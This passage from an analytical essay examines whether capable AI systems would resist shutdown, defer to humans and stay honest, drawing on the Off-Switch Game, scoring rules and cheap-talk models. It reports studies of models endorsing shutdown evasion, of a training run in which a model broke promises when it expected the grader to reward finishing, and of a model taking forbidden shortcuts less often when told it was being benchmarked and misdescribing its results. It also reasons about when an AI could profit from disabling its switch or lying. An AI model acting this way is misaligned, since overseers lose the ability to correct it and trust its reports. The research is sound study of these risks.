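In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen objects that no single goal determines everything a flexible agent does. Animals respond to many separate signals, such as a bitter taste or the crack of a twig, and each controls behavior in some circumstances. These values often conflict, which keeps any one of them from leading to extremes. Heylighen thinks language models are similar because they have absorbed many human values from text. In his view, a model asked to maximize paperclip production would look for plausible steps, which would never include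 turning people into paperclips.

Heylighen adds that an agent with one overriding goal would be hopelessly inefficient, because no computer could work out how to remove every obstacle to that goal. An agent making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and every living person, as well as how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites would mean more rust.

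This is a good reason to doubt that capable AI systems will pursue one goal relentlessly, but it is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence. People have many conflicting values, yet most people still save money and look before crossing the road. An agent also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice that somebody is about to switch it off.

Heylighen also argues that language models get their goals from users and have no drive of their own to survive. However, a goal that comes from a user can provide the same reason to avoid being shut down as any other goal. An assistant that has to finish a report by Friday can't do so if someone shuts it down on Thursday. Whether it acts on that reason depends on its other values, which come from training.

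### How easily instructions change the tendency

Existing models can at least show whether the tendency is hard to remove. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios that might tempt them to evade shutdown, copy themselves or avoid monitoring. Each prompt ended with one of two short instructions. One put uninterrupted completion of the task first and encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required openness and compliance with human overrides. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the response proposed or endorsed behaviour of the kind Bostrom's thesis predicts. The table gives the share of responses that did:

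| Model (parameters) | Told to put the task first | Told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Base (4 billion) | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Base (30 billion) | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct (4 billion) | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Instruct (30 billion) | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking (4 billion) | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Thinking (30 billion) | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base models were not trained as assistants, which probably explains why the second instruction had less effect on them. In the other models, a few words determined whether the behaviour was common or rare. The larger models accepted overrides slightly more often, but the gap between 4.2% and 2.8% is about one response, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences that small.

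The first instruction is close to a request for the behaviour, and the study reports no results without either instruction, so it does not show how often these models would try to avoid shutdown by default. It also measured written answers, not actions. It does show that competence at the level of these models does not determine whether they tend to avoid shutdown. Because the tendency responds to instructions, a malicious user can bring it out as easily as a developer can suppress it.

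### How traits spread in training

A disposition can also become common because it helps in many training tasks, even if the system has no goal and does not plan. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a *grader* (usually an automatic process) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Any trait that tends to accompany high scores can therefore become more common.

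*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 40% of a model's attempts contain careful comments, and these attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward overall is 0.58, and the covariance between comments and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.048. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share with comments rises by 0.048 / 0.58, or about 8 percentage points, to 48%. The grader may not have rewarded the comments themselves. Perhaps the model writes them when it has understood the problem, and that understanding leads to the higher reward.

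If no attempt has the trait, its covariance with reward is zero, so selection can't make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking* confirmed in a small simulation that traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, even though the reward never depended directly on the traits.

*Reward-seeking*, which means working out what would score highly and then doing it, is one trait that could spread in this way. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly by doing something the designers did not intend. A program for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a coding model might seek reward without hacking it if it considers rigging its tests but writes proper code because it expects the grader to catch the cheating.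 The result would look exactly like good behaviour.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is useful in any environment with a grader, while most tricks work in only a few. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If they run them all in one environment, a trick that works only there can get as much practice as reward-seeking. If they spread them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 10 rounds of practice, while reward-seeking can still get 1,000.

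*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In this model, reward-seeking can take over even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

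Reward-seeking helps in many training environments, but so do arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants. Varied training should therefore favour strategies that work in many environments over ones that work in only a few. It takes a further argument to show that reward-seeking will beat the better general strategies. One such argument is that graders, including people who rate answers, make mistakes, and a reward-seeking model gains from those mistakes.

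This complicates the case for using varied training to identify a system's goals. An orchard with ripe green apples can distinguish a robot that seeks ripe apples from one that seeks red ones. But a robot that seeks a high score will pick whatever the grader rewards in every orchard, so adding more orchards will not reveal its goal.

### Evidence from one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about their graders to distinguish a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to help its users.

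Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In the first set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The second set swaps the two. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader. The researchers first tried this method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

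They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later stages followed the grader's supposed preference more, whether it conflicted with users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other three, so the later stages had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

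In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the late-stage model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early-stage model did. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward. A similar gap appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

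These results come from a single run, mostly on coding tasks, and they do not generalize to every model. The pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Even among models that follow the grader, the effect varies widely in size. In one coding test, Højmark and colleagues measured an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour for gpt-oss-120b and only 2 for Kimi K2.5. In versions that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards, the gaps were 86 and 15 points.

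One common way of making models competent therefore seems to favour reward-seeking, at least in some cases. This is a weaker claim than saying that competence itself favours it, because a system that became equally capable through other training might not seek reward.

The method also does not show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model with some other goal could seek high scores to keep its developers from retraining it, an instance of Bostrom's second aim, keeping its present goals. Both kinds of model would follow the grader during training, but the second would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect anything it cared about.

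## Deference: when a capable system should trust another's judgement

Deference depends on expecting another's judgement to be better than one's own. A model that follows its grader to get a high score is not necessarily deferring, because it need not think the grader is right. Competence should help a system tell when another's judgement is likely to be better. The hard case is a system that knows more than the people who want it to defer to them.

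### The value of free information

Suppose a landowner can drill a well for $40,000. Water would be worth $100,000, and the chance of finding it is 0.5, so drilling is worth $10,000 on average. A surveyor who is right 80% of the time offers a free opinion first. If the surveyor predicts water, the chance rises to 0.8 and drilling is worth $40,000 on average. If the surveyor predicts no water, the chance falls to 0.2 and the landowner doesn't drill, because drilling would lose $20,000 on average. The two predictions are equally likely, so asking first is worth $20,000 on average, twice as much as drilling without asking.

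A surveyor who is right only 55% of the time would make no difference. Drilling would be worth $15,000 after a favourable prediction and $5,000 after an unfavourable one, so the landowner would drill either way and still gain $10,000 on average.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. If E stands for each possible answer:

sum over all E of P(E) × (best expected utility given E) ≥ best expected utility without asking

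This is true because the agent can always ignore the answer, and it changes its plan only if the answer makes another act look better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" unless certain conditions hold. Asking must not change the agent's options or what it wants. The agent must also maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update by the standard rule. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI systems will meet these last two conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent that thinks it might update incorrectly may also refuse, and real systems have reason to think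 so because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation. Still, a system that often turned down useful information would do badly at most tasks.

### Letting an expert decide

Good's agent hears the evidence and then decides for itself, whereas someone who defers to an expert accepts the expert's opinion, often without seeing the evidence behind it.

The simplest rule for deferring to an expert, which philosophers call Reflection, is to copy the expert's probabilities. *Deference done better* explains why this fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning unsure whether they are the one to trust. Suppose Nora learns that Dr Lee is the best-informed doctor in the hospital, but Lee thinks there is only a 70% chance of that. If Nora copied all of Lee's probabilities, she would have to assign a 70% chance to something she has just learned is true.

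Under a weaker rule, New Reflection, Nora learns Lee's probabilities and adopts those Lee would have after learning the same thing. This removes the contradiction but permits too much. Suppose a coin is under a red cup or a blue one, and an adviser always gives a probability of 0.2 to the cup that hides it. If the adviser learned which probabilities it had given, it could work out where the coin was. Nora can therefore satisfy New Reflection while thinking the two cups equally likely, even though she would lose every time if she let this adviser bet for her.

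*Deference done better* defends a rule that lies between the two, which is to prefer the expert's probabilities to one's own for any decision. Suppose another adviser gives the red cup a probability of 0.9 when the coin is under it, and the blue cup 0.8 when the coin is under that one. Nora should let this adviser bet for her because it always favours the correct cup, even though it is never certain.

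This rule is equivalent to one about estimates. For any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, and any number t:

Nora's estimate of X, once she learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, must be at least t

For any single quantity, following this rule and the matching rule for "at most t" is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Nora can therefore trust an expert on one question and not on another. For example, she may defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

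An expert can deserve this trust without being perfectly calibrated. The online post *local trust* gives the example of an overconfident adviser, Alice. She gives rain a probability of 20% on a third of days, 75% on another third and 95% on the rest, and it rains on 10%, 70% and 100% of those days. Nora can buy a ticket for $0.72 that pays $1 if it rains. She knows only that it rains on 60% of days, so on her own she would refuse. Alice would buy on the 75% days, losing $0.02 on average, and on the 95% days, gaining $0.28. Nora should therefore let Alice decide if the only alternative is to decide without her. She would do better, though, if she could hear Alice's forecasts and buy only on the 95% days.

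### How much weight a source deserves

If a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r, whichever answer is true, its answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by r / (1 − r). A surveyor who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, so if he predicts water at a site where its probability was 0.3, the probability rises to 0.63. Measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of this multiplier, his opinion provides 2 bits of evidence, and the opinion of a surveyor who is right 94% of the time provides about 4. A source that is right half the time provides no evidence. One that is right only 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, since its answers can be reversed. Two surveyors who rely on the same faulty instrument should be given less weight than two who work independently.

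A forecaster who gets these weights wrong will do worse. Over 100 wells, each with an even chance of water, a forecaster who ignores the first surveyor and always says 50% has a log loss of 100 bits. One who uses the surveyor's predictions correctly has a log loss of about 72 bits on average. In Vovk's betting game, Sceptic could use the second forecaster's probabilities to keep winning money from the forecaster who always says 50%. Competence therefore determines how much weight a system gives to a source with a known record, unless the system already has the same information from elsewhere.

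A capable system should defer to sources whose judgement is better than its own, but this does not require it to defer to people in general. A beginner at chess should let a grandmaster choose the move, but a program that beats every grandmaster should not. If nothing ever reveals whether a source was right, equally competent systems can disagree about how far to trust it.

### The Off-Switch Game

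People usually know more than a machine about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to argue that a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off.

In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the act and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

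Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −12 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the act when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be good or bad, however confident it is that the act is good. The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about whether the act is good. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to let itself be switched off.

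Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This is more than 1.2 as long as e is below about 44%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is better |
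|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 5.46 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 8.49 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 9.40 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 9.978 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.12% |

When the robot's certainty is 0.99, even a perfect human adds only 0.12. If the robot were completely certain, it would defer only to a human who never erred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

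High stakes can make a confident robot defer again. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −12, acting with a 0.99 chance of success would have an expected value of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. The robot's best option would then be to defer to any human who errs less than about half the time. So to stop deferring, the robot must be confident and also think that little would be lost if it were wrong.

Designers could keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but its decisions would then be worth less. If the evidence supports a confidence of 0.99 but the designers hold the robot at 0.6, it will defer to a human who errs 5% of the time, and its decisions will be worth 9.40 on average instead of 9.78. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more acts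 to choose from. Competition to build useful systems would therefore discourage this kind of safety measure.

### Which human mistakes matter

Humans may block good acts and allow bad ones at different rates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human mistakes and any beliefs the robot might hold. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chances that the human decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

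Deferring beats acting if the losses it prevents outweigh the gains it gives up:

(chance of a bad act) × (its average cost) × (chance that the human blocks it) > (chance of a good act) × (its average value) × (chance that the human blocks it)

For the robot that is 99% sure, the test becomes 0.12 × (chance of blocking a bad act) > 9.9 × (chance of blocking a good act). A human who blocks every bad act but also 2% of good ones fails, since 0.12 is less than 0.198. A human who misses half of all bad acts but never blocks a good one passes, since 0.06 is more than 0. So a confident robot will tolerate a careless supervisor more readily than an overcautious one. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that a robot with this kind of goal shuts down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

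In these versions the robot's beliefs are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them. The human first sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter they prefer in a risotto. The robot uses these to estimate the human's utility function, then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. If the human sometimes errs, the robot's uncertainty about the human's utility is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to be the best choice. If asking carries a utility penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs.

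Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty, with varying accuracy, made broadly similar decisions. The researchers conclude that even a rough representation of uncertainty is better than none.

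### Listening without deferring

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because a robot that defers gives up an option, while an agent that learns keeps all of its options. The robot can't hear the human's veto and then go ahead anyway. The argument for the Off-Switch Game nevertheless treats deferring and learning as closely analogous.

Suppose an act is worth 10 if it is good and −12 if it is bad. The robot is 99% sure that it is good, and the human errs 2% of the time. If the human vetoes the act, the probability that it is good falls to 0.67, but its expected value is still 0.67 × 10 − 0.33 × 12 = 2.7, so the robot would go ahead anyway. Listening to the human and then deciding for itself is worth 9.78 to the robot, the same as acting at once, while always deferring to the human is worth 9.70. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since listening doesn't lower the expected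 value, but the theorem doesn't support leaving the switch connected.

In this game, deferring beats acting exactly when a veto would convince the robot that it should stop. The robot therefore has a reason to permit a shutdown only if it would agree with it after hearing the human's decision.

Neth argues that if designers made the robot believe that people never send misleading signals, it would be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. Competence therefore tends to weaken deference, because a more capable system is often surer of what people want and knows more about how often they make mistakes.

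### Fully updated deference

The Off-Switch Game also assumes that the robot can learn more about what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, without this assumption, a robot might disable its switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide.

For the robot that is 60% sure, deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.46. But if the robot expects that studying the human's past choices would let it make the right decision 98% of the time, staying on to study them is worth 6 − 10.8 × 0.02 = 5.78. If the human might switch it off before it finishes, the robot has a reason to disable the switch now, even though it is still very unsure what the human wants.

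An AI that defers to people only because they know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know. It can also foresee this and resist shutdown in advance. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, arguing that it still isn't sure which colour they like. The AI asks, learns that the answer is red, and carries on with red paperclips. It was uncertain only about the colour, not about making paperclips, so its uncertainty didn't lead it to accept being switched off.

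The same article records an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the Off-Switch Game. Russell argued that the game also applies to staying on to observe people. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it should ask permission unless it is certain that observing is harmless. This is a good reply if people rarely make mistakes. But the limits in the table apply to observing too, so an AI that is nearly sure observing is harmless will tolerate very little human error.

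Russell also objected that the paperclip AI is certain of something terrible, and that it could be certain only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI with a broader prior would keep learning and act cautiously in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects that no further evidence is worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. Yudkowsky expects that, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, this average will be far from what people value.

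Even a small error in the AI's final estimate can have large effects. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit all of someone's past behaviour and still give almost any score to an act in a new environment. Russell suggested that if maximizing a slightly wrong estimate gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. That follows, but an AI could predict people's choices almost perfectly and still fall far short of 99.9%.

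If the AI's prior is good and the evidence leads it to what people really want, its refusal to stop would do little harm, since it would resist only shutdowns that people would regret. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system could be safe, but points out that people still couldn't correct it. The article concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would fix.

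I find no way for uncertainty alone to avoid this difficulty.

### Priors that leave out the truth

Suppose the system controlling a company's delivery drones assumes that residents want either fast deliveries or cheap ones, and gives zero probability to their wanting quiet streets. When residents ground the drones because of the noise, the system can't learn the reason and can only conclude that they want cheap deliveries or that they made a mistake. Once it has settled on one theory, further groundings look like more mistakes. Its estimate of the residents' error rate rises, and deferring to them seems even less worthwhile.

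A system can recover from a mistaken belief if it gives the truth some probability. Suppose it is 99% sure that a flight is good, and two people who each err 2% of the time independently veto it. The probability that the flight is good falls to 4%. But if the system starts out 100% sure, no number of vetoes will lower that probability.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes scenarios in which a mistaken prior over human preferences removes a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the Off-Switch Game.) Designers want an off switch largely in case they have made a mistake, but a mistake in the prior can make the robot disable the switch. Neth similarly objects that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but specifying the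 right prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

### What else could keep a system deferring?

These results suggest a dilemma. If evidence can settle what people want, a sufficiently capable system will learn it and no longer need to defer. If evidence can't settle it, further learning won't make the system defer either, and only its prior or its goal can.

The first half is too simple. People change their minds, fall ill and face new choices, so there is always more to learn about what they want. A medical system could be better than any doctor at choosing painkillers and still need to ask a patient how much something hurts. Many decisions also have to be made before all the evidence is available, and the example with a loss of 1,000 shows that a small remaining doubt can then be enough reason to defer. But in these cases the system needs people's information, and it will let them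 decide only as long as it expects to agree with them after hearing what they say.

The second half is more convincing. If two theories about a person's wishes both predict everything the person does, including every use of the off switch, a veto isn't evidence for one over the other, so the robot's response depends on its prior.

A designer might use this freedom to give the robot a prior that people who say "stop" are always right. A robot convinced that ignoring a stop command leads to disaster would never ignore one, so it would never test that belief, like an agent with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. However, the robot may learn from other situations that people make mistakes, and the prior would have to treat stop commands as an exception. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers can find priors that inherently favour deferring to people.

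Designers can also build deference into a system's goal. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, and learns from its rewards when to ask. Its incentive to permit oversight comes from those rewards rather than from uncertainty about what people want.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a robot the goal of preserving people's power to achieve their own ends, which can lead it to accept some kinds of control and refuse others. In one simulation, an active robot adds 10 points to its measure of that power, and each working button that lets a person stop the robot adds 1. For some probabilities of people pressing the buttons, the robot enables a pause button but not one that would destroy it, because people can undo a pause, but destroying the robot would permanently remove the 10 points.

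A simpler approach is to reward the robot for leaving its switch connected. When it is 99% sure that an act is good and the human errs 5% of the time, deferring lowers its expected payoff by 9.78 − 9.40 = 0.38, so a bonus of 0.5 would be enough. But if the stakes were a thousand times higher, deferring would lower the payoff by about 380, and the same bonus would be too small. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the task. For this to work at any stakes, stopping would have to outrank every possible gain from continuing.

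A robot with that priority would stop even when it was sure the human was wrong, so it would be corrigible without deferring to the human's judgement. Its designers would still have to build in that priority correctly. Carey recommends looking for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part works, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. However, Carey also finds difficulties with the simple ways of building such systems.

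## Honesty: believing the truth and saying it

People who consult an AI system that knows more than they do can't check most of its answers, so those answers are useful to them only if the system says what it believes. A landowner relies on a surveyor's opinion in the same way.

To give an honest and useful answer, a system needs accurate beliefs, the right degree of confidence in them, and a disposition to say what it believes. A competent system must have accurate beliefs about most things its predictions or tasks depend on, because errors there lead to wrong predictions or failed tasks. It must also have the right degree of confidence, as far as its decisions depend on it. For example, a medical system that treats its diagnoses as certain when only 70% are right will skip necessary tests.

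A model can know that it is unsure without saying so. Suppose it gives its best answer to a quiz question a 40% chance of being right. If the quiz adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for "I don't know", answering scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should admit that it doesn't know. If the quiz only counts right answers, the model should guess.

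Models don't always admit ignorance more often as they become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. We can't tell from this result whether the model was overconfident or knew it was guessing.

Whether a system says what it believes is free to vary as its competence grows. It depends on what the system wants and on what it gains or loses by its answers.

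### How the scoring changes the best report

Suppose a system believes there is a 0.7 chance of rain and has to report a probability, r. The penalty is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The system's expected penalty is:

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

This is lowest when r is 0.7, so the honest report is best. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The log loss used for the weather forecasters is also proper.

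Checking reports against outcomes is not enough by itself. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of the squared one, the system does best by reporting 1. And if the squared penalty measures the distance from the opinion of a rater who thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, the best report is 0.9:

| Report | Squared penalty, against the outcome | Plain penalty, against the outcome | Squared penalty, against the rater |
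|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The system's belief is 0.7 in every column. If half of the squared penalty came from the outcome and half from the rater, the best report would be 0.8, which neither the system nor the rater believes.

The scoring rule determines what a system reports if it aims for a low penalty, and greater competence only brings it closer to that report. A more capable system will better estimate the chance of rain under the first rule and the rater's opinion under the last. The late-stage version of o3 showed this dependence on scoring by keeping its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

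Developers can use a proper scoring rule for questions that eventually get an answer, such as tomorrow's weather. For many others, such as whether a legal strategy was wise, they have only a rater's opinion. A system that values honesty for its own sake could still report 0.7 to the rater and accept the penalty of 0.04, but it would have to learn to value honesty from something other than this scoring.

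### Advisers who want something different

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser will reveal to someone with different interests. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model.

Say a mechanic can see how worn a car's brakes are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The owner can't, and must decide how much to spend on them. The owner wants the spending to match the wear, while the mechanic wants it higher by a fixed amount, b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual spending and the spending they want. The mechanic can say anything without penalty and the owner can't check it, so economists call this *cheap talk*.

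Let b be 0.12. If the owner believed exact figures, the mechanic would report wear of 0.5 as 0.62. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.12, so the mechanic would have to add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. But the owner can still believe vaguer words. Suppose "light wear" means anything below 0.26 and "heavy wear" means anything above it. The owner then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 for "light" and 0.63 for "heavy". A mechanic who sees wear of exactly 0.26 wants spending of 0.38, which is equally far from both. Below 0.26 the mechanic prefers the owner to hear "light", and above it "heavy", so the mechanic has no reason to misuse either word.

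Each category has to be 4b wider than the one below it, so fewer fit as b grows. There can be seven categories if b is 0.01, four if it is 0.04, three if it is 0.08 and two if it is 0.12. If b is 0.25 or more, there is only one, and the mechanic's words carry no information. Economists call this *babbling*. Babbling can happen even when interests are close, because if the owner ignores everything the mechanic says, the mechanic has no reason to choose words carefully.

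The mechanic in this model knows the exact wear and reasons perfectly, so more competence would not make the advice more precise, but bringing the two people's interests closer together would.

The mechanic also loses from this arrangement. With two categories, the mechanic's average loss is about 0.050. If the mechanic were bound to report the exact wear, and the owner knew it, the loss would be b², or about 0.014. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains that cheap talk differs from *Bayesian persuasion*, the other main model of strategic communication, because the adviser cannot make such a binding commitment. An adviser can therefore gain from being disposed to honesty, provided that others can verify it. If people could inspect an AI system well enough to verify its honesty, being honest would help the system achieve many different goals.

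### What language models do as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the mechanic's role in an abstract form. Each model was given the true state, its own bias and the payoffs, then wrote a short message. The messages were far more informative than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the state fully revealed), they averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. The average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which too often failed to follow the required format.

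The models usually stated the true value plus their own bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, instead of telling them to be honest, made almost no difference.

The messages are informative, but it is hard to call them honest. A mechanic who reports 0.62 when the wear is 0.5 has said something false. An owner who knows the habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the truth, as the study's method for reading the messages did, but one who takes the figure at face value will spend the amount the mechanic wants. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that people often trust such messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives.

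The study also separated what the models could do from what they tended to do. Once the models were told how many categories the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. The reasoning models' greater competence therefore made them able to give strategically vague advice, but they did not do so unprompted.

### Does reputation make honesty pay?

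Most advisers deal with people more than once, and an adviser caught lying may lose future business. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and repeated interaction among the things that can make cheap talk credible. If reputation matters enough, a competent adviser with almost any goal would choose to be honest.

A calculation shows when this works. Suppose an adviser earns 1 from an honest consultation and 5 from a dishonest one. After each visit the client has a 90% chance of returning, so the adviser can expect nine more visits. A client who discovers a lie never comes back. One lie gains 4 now and risks losing 9 later, so it is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 4/9, or about 44%. If the chance of a return visit is only 50%, the adviser can expect just one more, and the lie is profitable even if the client is certain to discover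 it.

Reputation therefore favours honesty in long relationships about matters that people can check. A more capable adviser is better at foreseeing how a lie could hurt it in the long run, but also better at hiding lies and judging which ones nobody will discover. It could tell the truth about everything people can check and lie only about the rest, and its good record would make those lies more convincing. If it expected not to need anyone's trust after one last, very valuable lie, concern for its reputation would give it no reason to resist.

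A company that sells an AI model has much more to lose than a single adviser does, because one exposed lie could drive away customers everywhere. This gives the company a reason to train the model to be honest, but it doesn't give the model its own reason to be honest unless the model cares about the company's sales or about being used in the future.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they expect someone to look. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code, which at first led peralice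 to think the automatic grader had wrongly flagged it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the model may have read the added sentence as a hint about what the designers wanted. Still, an agent that was honest only to protect its reputation would behave in much the same way.

### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in March 2025, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

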